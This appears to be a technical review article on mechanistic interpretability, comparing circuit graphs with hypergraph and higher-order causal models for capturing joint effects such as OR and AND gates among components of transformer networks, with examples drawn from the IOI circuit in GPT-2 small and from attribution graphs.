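# Hypergraph and higher-order causal models as alternatives to circuit graphs

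## Circuit graphs and joint effects

A circuit graph is a diagram of the parts of a neural network that together produce one behaviour, with arrows for the connections between them. Researchers usually build one by scoring every connection and keeping those with high scores. Hypergraphs and higher-order causal models are alternatives in which a single link or number can apply to three or more parts at once. The argument for using them is based on joint effects. For example, a network may keep working when it loses either of two parts but fail when it loses both, and this can't be detected from separate scores for each part.

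Circuit graphs come from mechanistic interpretability, which studies the internal computations of neural networks as well as their inputs and outputs. Safety motivates much of this work. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that safety measures based on behaviour alone are not robust to failures such as deceptive alignment, in which a model only appears to share its developers' aims.

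### From a network to a graph

Most of the networks in question are transformers, the design behind current language models. A transformer takes in a text as a string of tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives every possible next token a score, its logit. The higher the logit, the more probable the token. In between lie the layers. Each layer holds several attention heads, which move information from one position in the text to another, and an MLP layer, a small network that transforms the information at each position separately. Heads and MLP layers add their outputs to a running total, the residual stream. After layer $\ell$ the total is

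$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell}\left(\mathrm{Attn}_k + \mathrm{MLP}_k\right),$$

where $h_0$ encodes the input text and the two terms in the sum are the contributions of layer $k$'s heads and of its MLP layer.

A head in layer 9 reads the whole sum, so it reads the output of a head in layer 2 directly. Researchers therefore draw an arrow from each component to the components of all later layers, not just the next one. No arrow points backwards, because the network computes its layers in order, so the graph is directed and acyclic. A component is any part that the researcher intervenes on: a neuron, an attention head, an MLP layer, or a learned feature (a pattern of activation picked out by a separate training procedure). Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, treat the level of detail as a choice made before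 any experiment. At the level they chose, GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model that is tiny by present standards, has about 32,000 edges.

A circuit is a subgraph of this large graph that accounts for some behaviour. The researcher defines the behaviour in advance with a set of prompts that elicit it and a metric for how strongly the model shows it.

Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024), in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, treat the network's computation graph as a causal graph in which each component is a cause that lies between input and output. A causal graph shows only which variables depend on which. A structural causal model also includes the function that computes each variable from its parents. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, start from the functions and derive the arrows. They define Y as a parent of X if changing Y changes X for at least one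 setting of the other variables. Intervening on a variable means replacing its function with a constant. All of this is available exactly for a trained network, but not for the weather or an economy, where nobody can set the small variables at will.

Because the definition says "at least one setting", an arrow exists if Y makes a difference under some circumstances. An edge score usually measures how much difference Y makes under a single circumstance, with every other connection as it was in an ordinary run. The wiring diagram and its functions together determine every joint effect in the network, because they can be used to compute the output for any combination of changes, whereas a list of edge scores may not be enough to do this. The main views on the subject differ over how much this gap matters in trained networks and what should replace the list.

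### Ablation, patching and edge scores

The simplest way to score a component is ablation, which removes the component's contribution and checks how the model's behavior changes. Zero ablation, the crudest form, sets the component's output to zero, but zero is an arbitrary value, and later components may rely on the average output as a baseline. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, got noisy results from zero ablation and switched to mean ablation, which replaces the component's output with its average over a reference set of texts.

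Activation patching is more selective, because the replacement comes from another input. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) illustrates this with two prompts about landmarks. The experimenter runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its activations. They then run it on "The Colosseum is in", replacing one component's activation with the saved one, and measure how far the logits shift from "Rome" towards "Paris". They repeat this for each component of interest. Both prompts are in English and ask for a landmark's location, so a component that handles only the language or the type of question will show no effect. The choice of the second prompt therefore determines which components the experiment can find.

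Patching can be done in two directions. Noising puts a value from a run on the altered ("corrupted") prompt into a run on the normal ("clean") prompt, to find which components the behaviour needs. Denoising puts a clean value into a corrupted run, to find which components are enough to restore the behaviour. Heimersheim and Nanda call the difference between the two underrated, and it is closely tied to joint effects.

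Edges get scores in the same way. Path patching, which Wang and colleagues introduced, changes what one component sends along chosen paths while everything else receives the original value. When path patching is applied to a single connection, the resulting change in the metric is that edge's score.

The standard early method for searching a whole graph is ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery), from Conmy and colleagues. It starts at the output and works back towards the input. At each node, it overwrites the incoming edges one at a time with their corrupted values and measures how far the output probabilities drift from those of the full model. It permanently removes an edge if doing so increases the drift by less than a threshold. Conmy and colleagues tried the method on prompts such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", which GPT-2 small completes with a number above 17. ACDC kept 68 of the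 roughly 32,000 edges, all of which earlier researchers had found by hand. The method was sensitive to the choice of corrupted prompts and metric, and it failed at some settings.

ACDC needs a separate run of the network for every edge it tests. Edge attribution patching, its faster successor, estimates all the edge scores from two forward passes and one backward pass. It multiplies the difference between an edge's clean and corrupted values by the gradient of the metric, which is the rate at which the metric changes when that value changes slightly. This is a linear approximation, and Barez and colleagues note that its scores may not fully capture interaction effects. Attribution graphs, a newer kind of circuit graph that traces a single prompt through learned features, also have additive edges, because parts of the network are held fixed.

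### One graph, three functions

In the cases below, two components, A and B, both feed a third, C. A and B are each 1 in a clean run and 0 when ablated, and the clean output is always 1. The damage from ablating a set S, written $v(S)$, is the clean output minus the output with S ablated. The interaction is the joint damage minus the sum of the two single damages.

| How C combines A and B | $v(A)$ | $v(B)$ | $v(AB)$ | Interaction |
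|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR: 1 if either is 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| AND: 1 only if both are 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Sum: half from each | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |

All three rows have the same graph, with two arrows into C. For the OR, ablating either component alone has no effect, so a researcher who ranks components by their scores would discard both. For the AND, ablating either component alone removes the same unit of output, so the scores add up to twice the effect of ablating both. The single-ablation scores add up to the joint effect only for the sum.

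The scores distinguish these three cases, but they do not determine the joint damage in general. Scores of 0 and 0 also fit a C that does not depend on A or B. Scores of 0.5 and 0.5 also fit a C that drops to 0.5 when it loses either input and stays there when it loses both, which makes the interaction −0.5.

Heimersheim and Nanda use the same two gates to show that noising and denoising give different results. Noising finds both inputs of an AND gate but neither input of an OR gate. Denoising does the reverse, because restoring one input is enough for an OR gate but has no effect on an AND gate. Denoising A moves from "both ablated" to "only B ablated", so it recovers $v(AB) - v(B)$. Subtracting the noising score $v(A)$ leaves exactly the interaction. With two components, a researcher who patches in both directions therefore already has the joint effect.

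ACDC recovers only half of the OR mechanism, and the order in which it tests the edges determines which half. If it tests A's edge first, nothing changes, so ACDC removes the edge. With A's edge gone, removing B's edge changes the output by the full unit, so B's edge stays. In the opposite order, A's edge stays instead. ACDC still does better than a ranking of single scores, because it tests each edge with the earlier deletions in place. Conmy and colleagues report one case in which the order affected their results.

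Arrangements other than an OR can also have damages of 0, 0 and 1. Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026), in *Slaying the Hydra*, borrow an example from the literature on causation. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's arrives first and shatters it, but Billy's would have shattered it if she had not thrown. The bottle survives only if both throws are removed, even though only Suzy's rock broke it. The counterpart in a network is a component that stays inactive until another one fails. Its interaction with that other component is +1, the same as for two components that are both always active. An interaction measures joint damage but does not show which of these mechanisms produced it.

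### The general formula

For more than two components the idea is to credit each set only with the damage that its smaller subsets leave unexplained. The interaction of a set T is an alternating sum of the damages of all its subsets:

$$I(T) = \sum_{S \subseteq T} (-1)^{|T|-|S|}\, v(S).$$

Here $|T|$ is the number of components in T, which is also the order of the interaction, and $v$ of the empty set is 0. For a single component the formula gives back its own damage, and for a pair it gives $v(AB) - v(A) - v(B)$, as in the table. For three components it is

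$$I(ABC) = v(ABC) - v(AB) - v(AC) - v(BC) + v(A) + v(B) + v(C).$$

This construction is a case of Möbius inversion, a standard device in combinatorics, and it can be run backwards. The damage from ablating a whole set M is the sum of the interactions of all its non-empty subsets:

$$v(M) = \sum_{\emptyset \neq T \subseteq M} I(T).$$

*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) proves that the damage from noising several components of a network at once can be decomposed without omitting any of it or counting any of it twice.

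Two small examples show what higher-order terms add. Suppose the output is 1 if any of three components is on. With all three on, ablating one or two does no damage, so all single scores and pair interactions are 0. The whole effect is in the triple interaction, which is +1, so measuring every pair would miss it. Now suppose the output is 1 only if all three are on. Ablating one, two or all three lowers it by 1, so each pair has interaction −1 and the triple has $1 - 3 + 3 = +1$. The single, pair and triple terms sum to the total effect, $3 - 3 + 1 = 1$.

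Throughout, a positive interaction between two components means that ablating both does more damage than ablating each one separately does in total, and a negative interaction means that it does less. For larger sets, the interaction compares the joint damage with all the smaller interactions combined. The sign is then no longer a simple guide to the mechanism, because the three-way interaction was +1 for both the three-way OR and the three-way AND.

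*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* uses the opposite sign in a quantity called INT, which measures the interaction between one component and everything in the model that bypasses it. INT is the noising score minus the denoising score, so it is −1 for an input of the two-way OR and +1 for an input of the AND. The shortcut that worked for two components fails when many act in parallel, because INT then combines every interaction of order two or more that includes the component. A positive pairwise interaction and a negative three-way interaction can therefore cancel.

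All these numbers are calculated from damages, so they depend on the metric, the prompts and the replacement values. For example, two heads whose effects on a logit are additive will usually show some interaction if the metric is probability, because probability is a nonlinear function of the logit.

### Hyperedges

An ordinary graph has no natural way to represent an interaction of order three, because each edge joins only two nodes. A hypergraph instead uses hyperedges, which can each join any number of nodes. In *A statistical perspective on higher-order interactions modeling*, Matias (2026) counts $2^n - n - 1$ possible hyperedges on $n$ nodes, excluding single nodes and the empty set. For 26 components, that is about 67 million hyperedges, compared with 325 possible pairs. Matias also shows that flattening a hypergraph into a graph, by joining every two nodes that share a hyperedge,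 loses information. If the resulting edges link A to B, B to C and A to C, a reader can't tell whether they represent three pairwise interactions or one three-way interaction. A graph can avoid this loss if it has a second kind of node, one for each hyperedge, with edges to that hyperedge's members.

Network scientists disagree about whether hyperedges are needed. Peixoto (2026), in *Higher orders need higher standards*, objects to the common claim that graphs encode only pairwise interactions. A graph specifies each node's neighbours, and the function on those neighbours can combine them in any way. Peixoto, Peel and colleagues (2026) make the argument formally in *Graphs are maximally expressive for higher-order interactions*. Moutuou (2026), in *Graphs as focal interaction systems in higher-order dynamics*, accepts that sufficiently general functions on a graph can reproduce the behaviour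 of a higher-order system, but argues that the graph may then no longer explicitly record which nodes act as a group and in what roles. *Beyond expressiveness in pairwise and higher-order models* (2026) similarly argues that evaluating the same function on a graph does not remove higher-order information.

Peixoto's point is right for neural networks. In the example above, C has two parents and its function is an OR, and that description is complete. But the joint effect is lost when the researcher then replaces the function with a single number on each arrow.

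### The indirect object identification circuit

Much of the evidence about joint effects comes from one circuit in GPT-2 small, which Wang and colleagues worked out by hand in 2022. The model has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. Researchers usually label a head by its layer and number, both counted from zero, so L9H9 is head 9 of layer 9.

The task is indirect object identification (IOI). Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". The metric is the logit difference, which is the logit of the right name minus the logit of the repeated one. It averaged 3.56 across 100,000 such sentences, and the right name had the higher logit in 99.3% of them. For mean ablation, Wang and colleagues averaged activations over sentences with the same grammar but three unrelated names, which removes the information that one name occurs twice.

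A simple way to solve the task is to find the names, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the other. Wang and colleagues found 26 attention heads, in seven groups, that carry out roughly this procedure.

| Group | Heads | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2 | Copy information about a name to the position after it |
| Duplicate-token | 3 | Detect that a name has occurred before and pass on where |
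| Induction | 4 | Do the same by another route, with the help of the previous-token heads |
| S-inhibition | 4 | Turn the name movers' attention away from the repeated name (S is for subject) |
| Name mover | 3 | Attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output |
| Negative name mover | 2 | Write against the name they attend to, which lowers the model's confidence |
| Backup name mover | 8 | Take over the copying when the name movers are gone |

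Each kind of head seemed to exist in several copies, and Wang and colleagues found the backup heads while checking for copies they had missed. They knocked out all three name movers (L9H6, L9H9 and L10H0) at once. The logit difference fell by only 5%, far less than expected given that these heads had the strongest positive direct effect on the output. Using path patching on the damaged model, they then found other heads that now did the copying, and labelled the eight strongest as backups. They guessed that the model had learned to tolerate such losses through dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, but they did not test this.

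Heimersheim and Nanda suggest thinking of a head and its backup as an OR gate, though an imperfect one, since in a case they cite the backup made up for only about 70% of the loss. Later measurements of the IOI interactions also found that some of the eight backup heads hardly respond when the name movers are removed, so the comparison is approximate for them too.

A second joint effect in the same work gets much less attention. Knocking out any single MLP layer after the first left the model good at the task, but knocking out all eleven together left it unable to do the task. There must be large positive interactions among these layers, but these two results cannot show whether the interactions are between pairs of layers or among larger sets.

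Wang and colleagues saw that redundancy of this kind undermines the obvious test of a circuit. That test is faithfulness: knock out everything outside the circuit and see whether the behaviour survives. Their 26 heads passed well enough, with 87% of the full model's logit difference. But imagine a model that runs two identical circuits in parallel and takes the OR of their results. Either one alone is perfectly faithful, and an account that names only one is still wrong about the model. They therefore added a criterion of completeness. For every subset K of the circuit, the circuit without K should perform about as well as the full model without K. In the terms used here, joint ablations should do about as much harm to the circuit as they do to the model. (Their third criterion, minimality, asks that the circuit contain no idle parts.)

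A smaller circuit without the backup and negative heads was about as faithful as the full one, but knocking out random sets or whole groups of heads showed that it was incomplete. The full circuit passed both of those tests but failed when Wang and colleagues built the knockout set K one head at a time to make the mismatch as large as possible. The worst sets they found gave a gap of 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. These sets mixed heads from several groups, and the researchers could not make sense of most of them. They also could not test every K, because the number of subsets grows exponentially with the size of the circuit.

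According to Vaidyanathan and colleagues in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, the IOI circuit has since become the most common benchmark for methods that locate behaviour in a network. They attribute this partly to the group knockouts that revealed the backups, a method no longer commonly used because it does not scale.

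## The view that ordinary graphs are enough

Some network scientists hold that ordinary graphs can express everything that hypergraphs can. The opposing view still appears in work such as *Higher Structures in Deep Learning* (2026), which holds that links among three or more parts require hyperedges and that a pairwise network model would be insufficient.

### Neighbourhoods and functions

The argument that Peixoto and colleagues published in February 2026 starts from the distinction between a node's neighbours, which are the other nodes that can affect it, and the function that combines them. If node $i$ has state $x_i$ and its neighbours have states $x_{\partial i}$, then $x_i$ changes at the rate

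$$\dot{x}_i = f_i(x_i, x_{\partial i}),$$

where $f_i$ can be any function. The same applies to systems that compute $x_i$ outright, as a neural network does. The model is pairwise only if the function happens to split into one term per neighbour:

$$f_i(x_i, x_{\partial i}) = g_i(x_i) + \sum_{j \in \partial i} h_{ij}(x_i, x_j).$$

Many long-established graph models do not split in this way. In the random Boolean networks that Stuart Kauffman introduced in 1969 to model gene regulation, each node has a randomly filled truth table over all its inputs. A threshold unit, an ancestor of the artificial neuron, outputs 1 if the weighted sum of its inputs reaches a threshold. With two inputs of weight 1, a threshold of 1 makes the unit an OR gate and a threshold of 2 makes it an AND gate. The two gates can therefore have the same arrows and weights and differ only in the threshold, which belongs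 to the receiving node.

Peixoto and colleagues go further and argue that hypergraph models are special cases of graph models. In the hypergraph models they discuss, a hyperedge joining nodes 1, 2 and 3 puts the same function of all three states into each node's equation. A graph model allows this but doesn't require it. Node 1 could depend jointly on nodes 2 and 3 while neither depends on node 1, in which case no such hyperedge exists. Dependence is always one-way like this in neural networks that compute their layers in order, because later components depend only on earlier ones. Hyperedges can also have directions, but Peixoto and colleagues object that this requires arbitrary decisions about how to order a group.

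They also examine behaviour that other researchers had attributed to hypergraphs, such as contagion that takes off abruptly. The calculations behind these results replace each possible group with an average over all groups, which discards the hypergraph's structure. The same abrupt changes appear on tree-like graphs, which contain no closed groups. These changes come from a function that requires several neighbours to be active at once.

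### The reply that reverses the containment

Two weeks later, Moutuou (2026), in *Graphs are focal hypergraphs*, argued that graph models are the special case. When a model runs on a graph, each node is updated from its closed neighbourhood, which is the node itself plus its neighbours. Moutuou treats this set as a hyperedge with one privileged member, the focal node, which is the only one that the hyperedge updates. In a general hypergraph model, every hyperedge $e$ can update all its members:

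$$\dot{x}_i = \sum_{e \ni i} \Psi_{e,i}(x_e).$$

Here $x_e$ stands for the states of the members of $e$, and $\Psi_{e,i}$ is the contribution of $e$ to node $i$. Setting $\Psi_{e,i}$ to zero for every member except the focal one recovers the graph model.

Moutuou's example is a chain of four nodes, 1–2–3–4. On the graph, node 1 can depend only on itself and node 2. If the neighbourhood of node 2, which is {1, 2, 3}, becomes a full hyperedge, node 1 can also depend on node 3. But Peixoto and colleagues could get the same result by adding an ordinary edge between 1 and 3.

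The two sides therefore mean different things by "graph". For Peixoto and colleagues, a graph model can use any edges and any functions on the resulting neighbourhoods, while a hypergraph model must use shared, symmetric functions. Moutuou takes the edges as given, with one recipient per neighbourhood, and leaves the hypergraph's functions free. Each side's containment claim is correct for the classes it compares. If graph and hypergraph models can both use any links and any functions, they can produce exactly the same dynamics. *Beyond expressiveness in pairwise and higher-order models* makes a similar diagnosis of the February argument, which restricted only one of the two classes.

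Moutuou objects that a graph may not record which nodes act as a group. This matters for the force among three nucleons in an atomic nucleus, where no particle is the natural recipient, but much less for neural networks. Moutuou lists a neuron firing in response to all its inputs as a focal interaction, meaning one with a definite recipient, and recommends graphs for such interactions because graphs are simpler. Interactions in a transformer also have definite recipients, so the two sides agree that graphs suit them.

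### Parity

Three-input parity is a good test of what this agreement is worth. Its output is 1 if an odd number of the inputs A, B and C are 1, and 0 otherwise. The graph is as plain as possible, with three arrows into one node. The function, as *Beyond expressiveness in pairwise and higher-order models* writes it out for inputs $a$, $b$ and $c$, is

$$p(a,b,c) = a + b + c - 2(ab + ac + bc) + 4abc.$$

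No set of additive edge weights can reproduce this. To see why, hold C at 0, so that the output is 1 when exactly one of A and B is 1 (the "exclusive or"). Any function $f$ that adds a contribution from A to a contribution from B must satisfy

$$f(0,0) + f(1,1) = f(1,0) + f(0,1),$$

because each side contains the same four contributions. For the exclusive or, the left side is 0 and the right side is 2. The last term of the formula for $p$ means that adding terms for pairs of inputs would not be enough either.

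Edge scores do badly here for a related reason. Switching A from 0 to 1 raises the output if B and C are equal and lowers it if they differ. The signed effect of each edge therefore averages to zero over all input combinations, even though flipping any one input always changes the output.

Peixoto and colleagues doubt that functions of many inputs should ever count as irreducible. They argue, among other things, that any function of several discrete inputs can be rewritten as a function of a single sum. For example, the exclusive or of $a$ and $b$ equals $h(a + 2b)$, where $h$ is 1 for the values 1 and 2 and 0 for the values 0 and 3. They concede that functions like $h$ can be arbitrarily complicated. *Beyond expressiveness in pairwise and higher-order models* replies that the rewriting moves the joint dependence into $h$ without decomposing it.

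Peixoto and colleagues also argue from description length. Writing out an arbitrary function of $k$ binary inputs takes $2^k$ bits, so any function that scientists can use for large $k$ must have a shorter description. They infer that such a function can be broken down, but parity is a counterexample. Its rule, "check whether the number of 1s is odd", is short for any number of inputs, yet the function has a term that involves all of them. Conversely, a sum with thousands of random weights has a long description and no joint terms. The same reply proves that a function's interaction order, the largest number of variables that must appear together in one term, is the same in every exact representation, so changing from a hypergraph to a graph cannot lower it.

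A graph with more nodes can still show parity using ordinary weighted edges. Suppose three threshold units each add up A, B and C with weight 1, and their thresholds are 1, 2 and 3. The first unit's output minus the second's plus the third's equals the parity of A, B and C. All the connections are additive, and the joint dependence comes from the thresholds. Whether a circuit graph contains a joint effect at one node or spreads it over several depends partly on what the researcher counts as a component.

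### Translating between graphs and hypergraphs

A graph with an extra node for each hyperedge is called a factor graph when the extra nodes, the factors, stand for functions that relate variables. Replacing each factor with a hyperedge that joins its neighbours converts the graph back into a hypergraph. Peixoto points out that any model for generating hypergraphs is therefore also a model for generating graphs with two kinds of node.

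Joining every pair of nodes that share a hyperedge loses information that can matter for behaviour. In an example from *Beyond expressiveness in pairwise and higher-order models*, four components form either one group of four or four overlapping groups of three. Joining pairs gives the same six edges in both cases, but the factor graph has one factor and four edges in the first case and four factors and twelve edges in the second. Suppose a component switches on when all the other members of at least one of its groups are on. If components 2 and 3 are on and 4 is off, component 1 stays off in the first case and switches on in the second.

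A structural causal model also converts easily to a factor graph. Each variable gets one factor, connected to the variable and its parents. A parity function of A, B and C becomes a single factor connected to the three inputs and the output.

Going from a factor graph to a causal model is harder, because a factor records that some variables constrain each other but not which of them responds to the others. Suppose A and B are independent fair coins and C is their exclusive or. The factor that connects them allows the four combinations with an even number of 1s. The same factor fits a system in which B and C are the coins and A is their exclusive or, and the two systems produce identical observations. If we set C to 1 by hand in the first system, we override C's function, and A and B remain independent coins. If we do the same in the second, A is still the exclusive or of B and C, so it always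 takes the opposite value to B.

A factor graph therefore predicts the results of interventions only if each factor gives one variable as a function of its parents and the graph marks which variable that is. Moutuou makes the same point about structure, noting that two hypergraphs that differ only in their focal nodes can become the same factor graph. In a neural network, the order of the layers shows which variable each factor determines. Factors that a researcher infers from ablation results are less certain, because several factorisations may fit the same results.

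Experimenters also can't do the same things with factors as with components. *Beyond expressiveness in pairwise and higher-order models* notes that adding a node for each group commits a model to treating groups as things one could remove or measure. But a factor that represents an OR inside component C has no activation of its own, so an experimenter can't patch it separately from C.

### Making the edges additive

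In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) found another way to keep an ordinary graph. They rebuilt a model's computation on one prompt so that the effects on each node add together. In the resulting attribution graph, most nodes are learned features, and the edges are direct effects between nodes. They applied the method to an 18-layer research model and to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from 2024.

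Three parts of a transformer stand in the way of additive edges, and each needs its own treatment:

- **MLP layers** combine their inputs nonlinearly. The researchers train a substitute, a cross-layer transcoder, whose features each read the residual stream at one layer and help to reconstruct the MLP outputs at that layer and all later ones. An effect can then pass from feature to feature without going through the original MLP.
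- **Attention patterns** determine how much each position in the text reads from each other position, and they depend on the contents of both. The researchers freeze them at the values they had on the prompt. A head then passes on a fixed linear function of what it reads.
- **Normalisation** divides the residual stream by a measure of its size before each layer reads it. The researchers freeze this divisor too.

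The transcoder's reconstruction is imperfect. Adding the remaining error for a given prompt back as a constant makes the activations and outputs match the original model's exactly on that prompt.

If a source feature $s$ has activation $a_s$ and its linear connection to a target $t$ has weight $w_{s \to t}$, the edge between them is $a_s w_{s \to t}$. The target's total input, its pre-activation, is the sum of its incoming edges:

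$$h_t = \sum_s a_s\, w_{s \to t}.$$

This gives each edge an exact meaning. No two sources interact in their direct effect on $h_t$, and their shares don't depend on the order in which a researcher removes them, whereas order does matter in ACDC's search.

### What the construction moves out of sight

Contributions are additive only up to the pre-activation $h_t$. A feature outputs $h_t$ if $h_t$ exceeds a threshold and zero otherwise. Suppose two sources each contribute 3, so each edge has weight 3 regardless of the threshold. If the threshold is 2, removing either source lowers the output from 6 to 3 and removing both lowers it to 0, so there is no interaction. If the threshold is 5, removing either source already lowers the output to 0, as in an AND gate, and the interaction is −6.

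Ameisen and colleagues found that this design shapes how features do arithmetic. A single feature can't respond to both 1+4 and 2+3 unless it also responds to 1+3 or 2+4. This follows from the same identity that rules out an additive exclusive or. A feature for "the sum is 5" therefore needs intermediate features. When Haiku adds 36 and 59, one such feature responds when the first number ends in 6 and the second ends in 9. The edges into this feature show only two separate contributions, so a reader learns about the combination from the feature's label and its behaviour on other sums.

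Freezing the attention patterns leaves more out of the graph. When asked a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, the model correctly answered "B". The attribution graph traced this answer to a feature for text that follows "(b)", but omitted how the model had identified 1945 as the right year, because that step ran through attention. An attention score multiplies information from the position that reads by information from the position it reads from, so it is naturally attributed to pairs of features. Freezing the patterns removes these joint effects, which later methods try to add back. The researchers also kept the patterns frozen when they tested their graphs by perturbing features, so these tests could not detect effects that work by changing attention.

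The constants that correct the transcoder's errors appear in the graph as error nodes, which affect other nodes but have no inputs. With the largest transcoders, the normalised reconstruction error averaged about 11.5% for the 18-layer model and 21.7% for Haiku. When a request for malware was disguised with scrambled spelling and capitals, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, and the researchers could not trace why the model refused. The graph also omits inactive features by default. In one case, the model answered a question because features for a known name had suppressed a "can't answer" feature, and a graph of active features doesn't show that suppression.

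Finally, each graph describes only one prompt. Ameisen and colleagues compare it to a Taylor approximation, which matches a function at one point and can diverge from it elsewhere. When they perturbed the rebuilt model and the original in the same way, the effects one layer later pointed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means identical directions), but the discrepancies grew considerably over further layers. The graphs were better at predicting which features affect each other. The influence they assigned to pairs of features had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effects of ablations. There are also weights that apply to all prompts, but they are hard to interpret because many of them connect features that are never active together.

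### Summaries and searches

The claim about expressive power still holds, but a trained network's functions, though known exactly, are too large to read. In GPT-2 small, a head in layer 9 comes after 108 heads in earlier layers. A table of its output for every way of ablating those heads would have $2^{108}$ rows, about $3 \times 10^{32}$, for a single prompt. A list of 108 edge scores is readable, but it is accurate only to the extent that the heads' effects are additive.

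*Beyond expressiveness in pairwise and higher-order models* proposes choosing between summaries by their total length, which counts the bits needed to describe the links, the functions and whatever the model predicts wrongly. Ordinary edges give the shorter total when effects are additive. Hyperedges can give the shorter total when groups act together, because naming a group once is shorter than naming all its pairs. For separate groups of $k$ nodes in a very large network, the list of pairs is about $k-1$ times as long. Peixoto also accepts that hypergraphs should be preferred where they give shorter or more predictive descriptions. In *Higher-order links and broken standards*, Manlio De Domenico, one of Peixoto's co-authors, likewise rejects the conclusion that researchers should never use hypergraphs, and advises them to establish what they know about neighbourhoods and groups before choosing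 functions.

Researchers also have to decide which ablations to run. Single and pairwise ablations miss a three-way OR whether the researcher uses an ordinary graph or a hypergraph. Someone who keeps the ordinary graph still needs a way to find these sets of components and somewhere to record them.

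## The view that graphs need labels for joint effects

One modest reform keeps the circuit graph and marks where inputs combine non-additively. The graph stays readable, and the marks record some of the information that a single number per arrow leaves out. Hang Chen and colleagues at Xi'an Jiaotong University mark edges as inputs to logic gates. Researchers at Anthropic list the pairs of features that make an attention head attend to one position in the text rather than another.

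### Three gates

*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) defines a gate by how a receiving component, B, responds when a researcher ablates its inputs. The AND and OR gates are the same as before, except that they can have any number of inputs. In an ADDER gate, each ablated input removes part of B's effect, which reaches zero only when all the inputs are ablated.

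Chen and colleagues added this third gate to the two that Heimersheim and Nanda used in 2024, and based a labelling procedure on the contrast between noising and denoising.

They built each gate in a toy transformer with two attention heads. Each head sends 1 to B, except in the ADDER, where the second head sends 1.5. B sums what it receives to get $x$, then applies a function built from ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0.

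| Gate | B's function | Both heads intact | One ablated | Both ablated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | $\mathrm{ReLU}(x-1)$ | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| OR | $1-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$ | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| ADDER | $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ | 2.5 | 1.5 or 1 | 0 |

Noising one head takes the model from both heads intact to one ablated, which changes the output of the AND gate but not the OR gate. Denoising one head takes the model from both heads ablated to one ablated, which changes the output of the OR gate but not the AND gate. The ADDER gate's output changes in both experiments.

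Chen and colleagues label a real circuit by running the same search twice, once with noising and once with denoising. They label an edge AND if it appears only in the noising circuit, OR if it appears only in the denoising circuit, and ADDER if it appears in both. This at most doubles the running time. It also finds large OR gates with little computation, because restoring any one input in a corrupted run restores the output.

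### Gates in GPT-2 small

Chen and colleagues tested the procedure on GPT-2 small with three tasks: indirect object identification, the "war lasted from 1517 to 15" prompts, and agreement in sentences such as "Many girls insulted themselves". Their search methods were ACDC, edge attribution patching, and Edge Pruning, which uses gradient descent to learn how much of each edge to keep.

To check the labels, Chen, Zhu and colleagues removed one or two edges into the same component and measured that component's remaining effect on the output, using KL divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The figures below are from the final version of their work, except for the last column, which applies this report's formula for a pairwise interaction to those figures.

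| Label | Both edges kept | One ablated | Both ablated | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 0.50 | 0.02 or 0.04 | 0 | −0.44 |
| OR | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0 | +0.26 |
| ADDER | 0.65 | 0.32 or 0.36 | 0 | +0.03 |

These are close to the ideal gates. The labels also fit Wang and colleagues' earlier findings on the IOI heads. AND edges into a component usually came from heads with different roles, such as the duplicate-token and previous-token heads that induction heads both needed input from. OR edges nearly always came from heads with the same role, such as several induction heads feeding one S-inhibition head. The three name movers fed the output through an ADDER.

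The practical gain is in completeness. Chen and colleagues measure this by removing the whole circuit from the model and testing how accurately the model then does the task, whereas Wang and colleagues knock out many subsets of the circuit. Lower accuracy is better because it means that fewer working parts remain outside the circuit. Chen and colleagues chose their test because the older one gave unstable results. With five sampled subsets, ACDC's score was 1.1 with a standard deviation of 1.6.

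| IOI accuracy after removing a 1,000-edge circuit | Noising only | Denoising only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 40% | 34% | 33% |
| Edge attribution patching | 39% | 29% | 26% |
| Edge Pruning | 32% | 27% | 26% |

Most of the improvement comes from denoising. Noising is kept to improve faithfulness, because a denoising circuit can lack inputs that an AND gate needs. Circuits from the combined search were about as faithful as noising circuits and more faithful than denoising circuits. In the May 2025 version, Chen and colleagues conceded that they could not easily show their circuits were better than existing ones, because theirs were not clearly more faithful.

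The proportions of gate types are limited evidence about the network because they depend partly on the method used to find the circuit. Among 1,000 edges for IOI, ACDC's combined circuit had between 259 and 429 edges of each type. Edge Pruning's had 605 ADDER edges on the same task in the same model. Chen and colleagues explain that Edge Pruning favours edges with large individual effects, which disadvantages AND and OR gates because their inputs share one effect.

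The cut-off matters too. If the noising circuit is much larger than the denoising circuit, it contains ADDER edges that the smaller circuit has no room for, and the procedure mislabels them as AND. If the denoising circuit is much larger, ADDER edges become OR edges. Chen and colleagues therefore give the two circuits equal numbers of edges. But two sets of equal size always have equally many unshared members, so this choice forces the initial numbers of AND and OR edges to match, whatever the network is like. (The counts above come from combined circuits that they cut to a fixed size, so those can differ.)

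### What three labels leave out

AND and OR are the extreme cases of a component that switches on when at least $k$ of its $n$ inputs are on. Noising one input changes the output only if $k = n$ (AND), and denoising one input changes it only if $k = 1$ (OR). For any $k$ in between, neither changes the output. For example, if a component needs two of its three inputs, single-edge scores show no effect under either noising or denoising.

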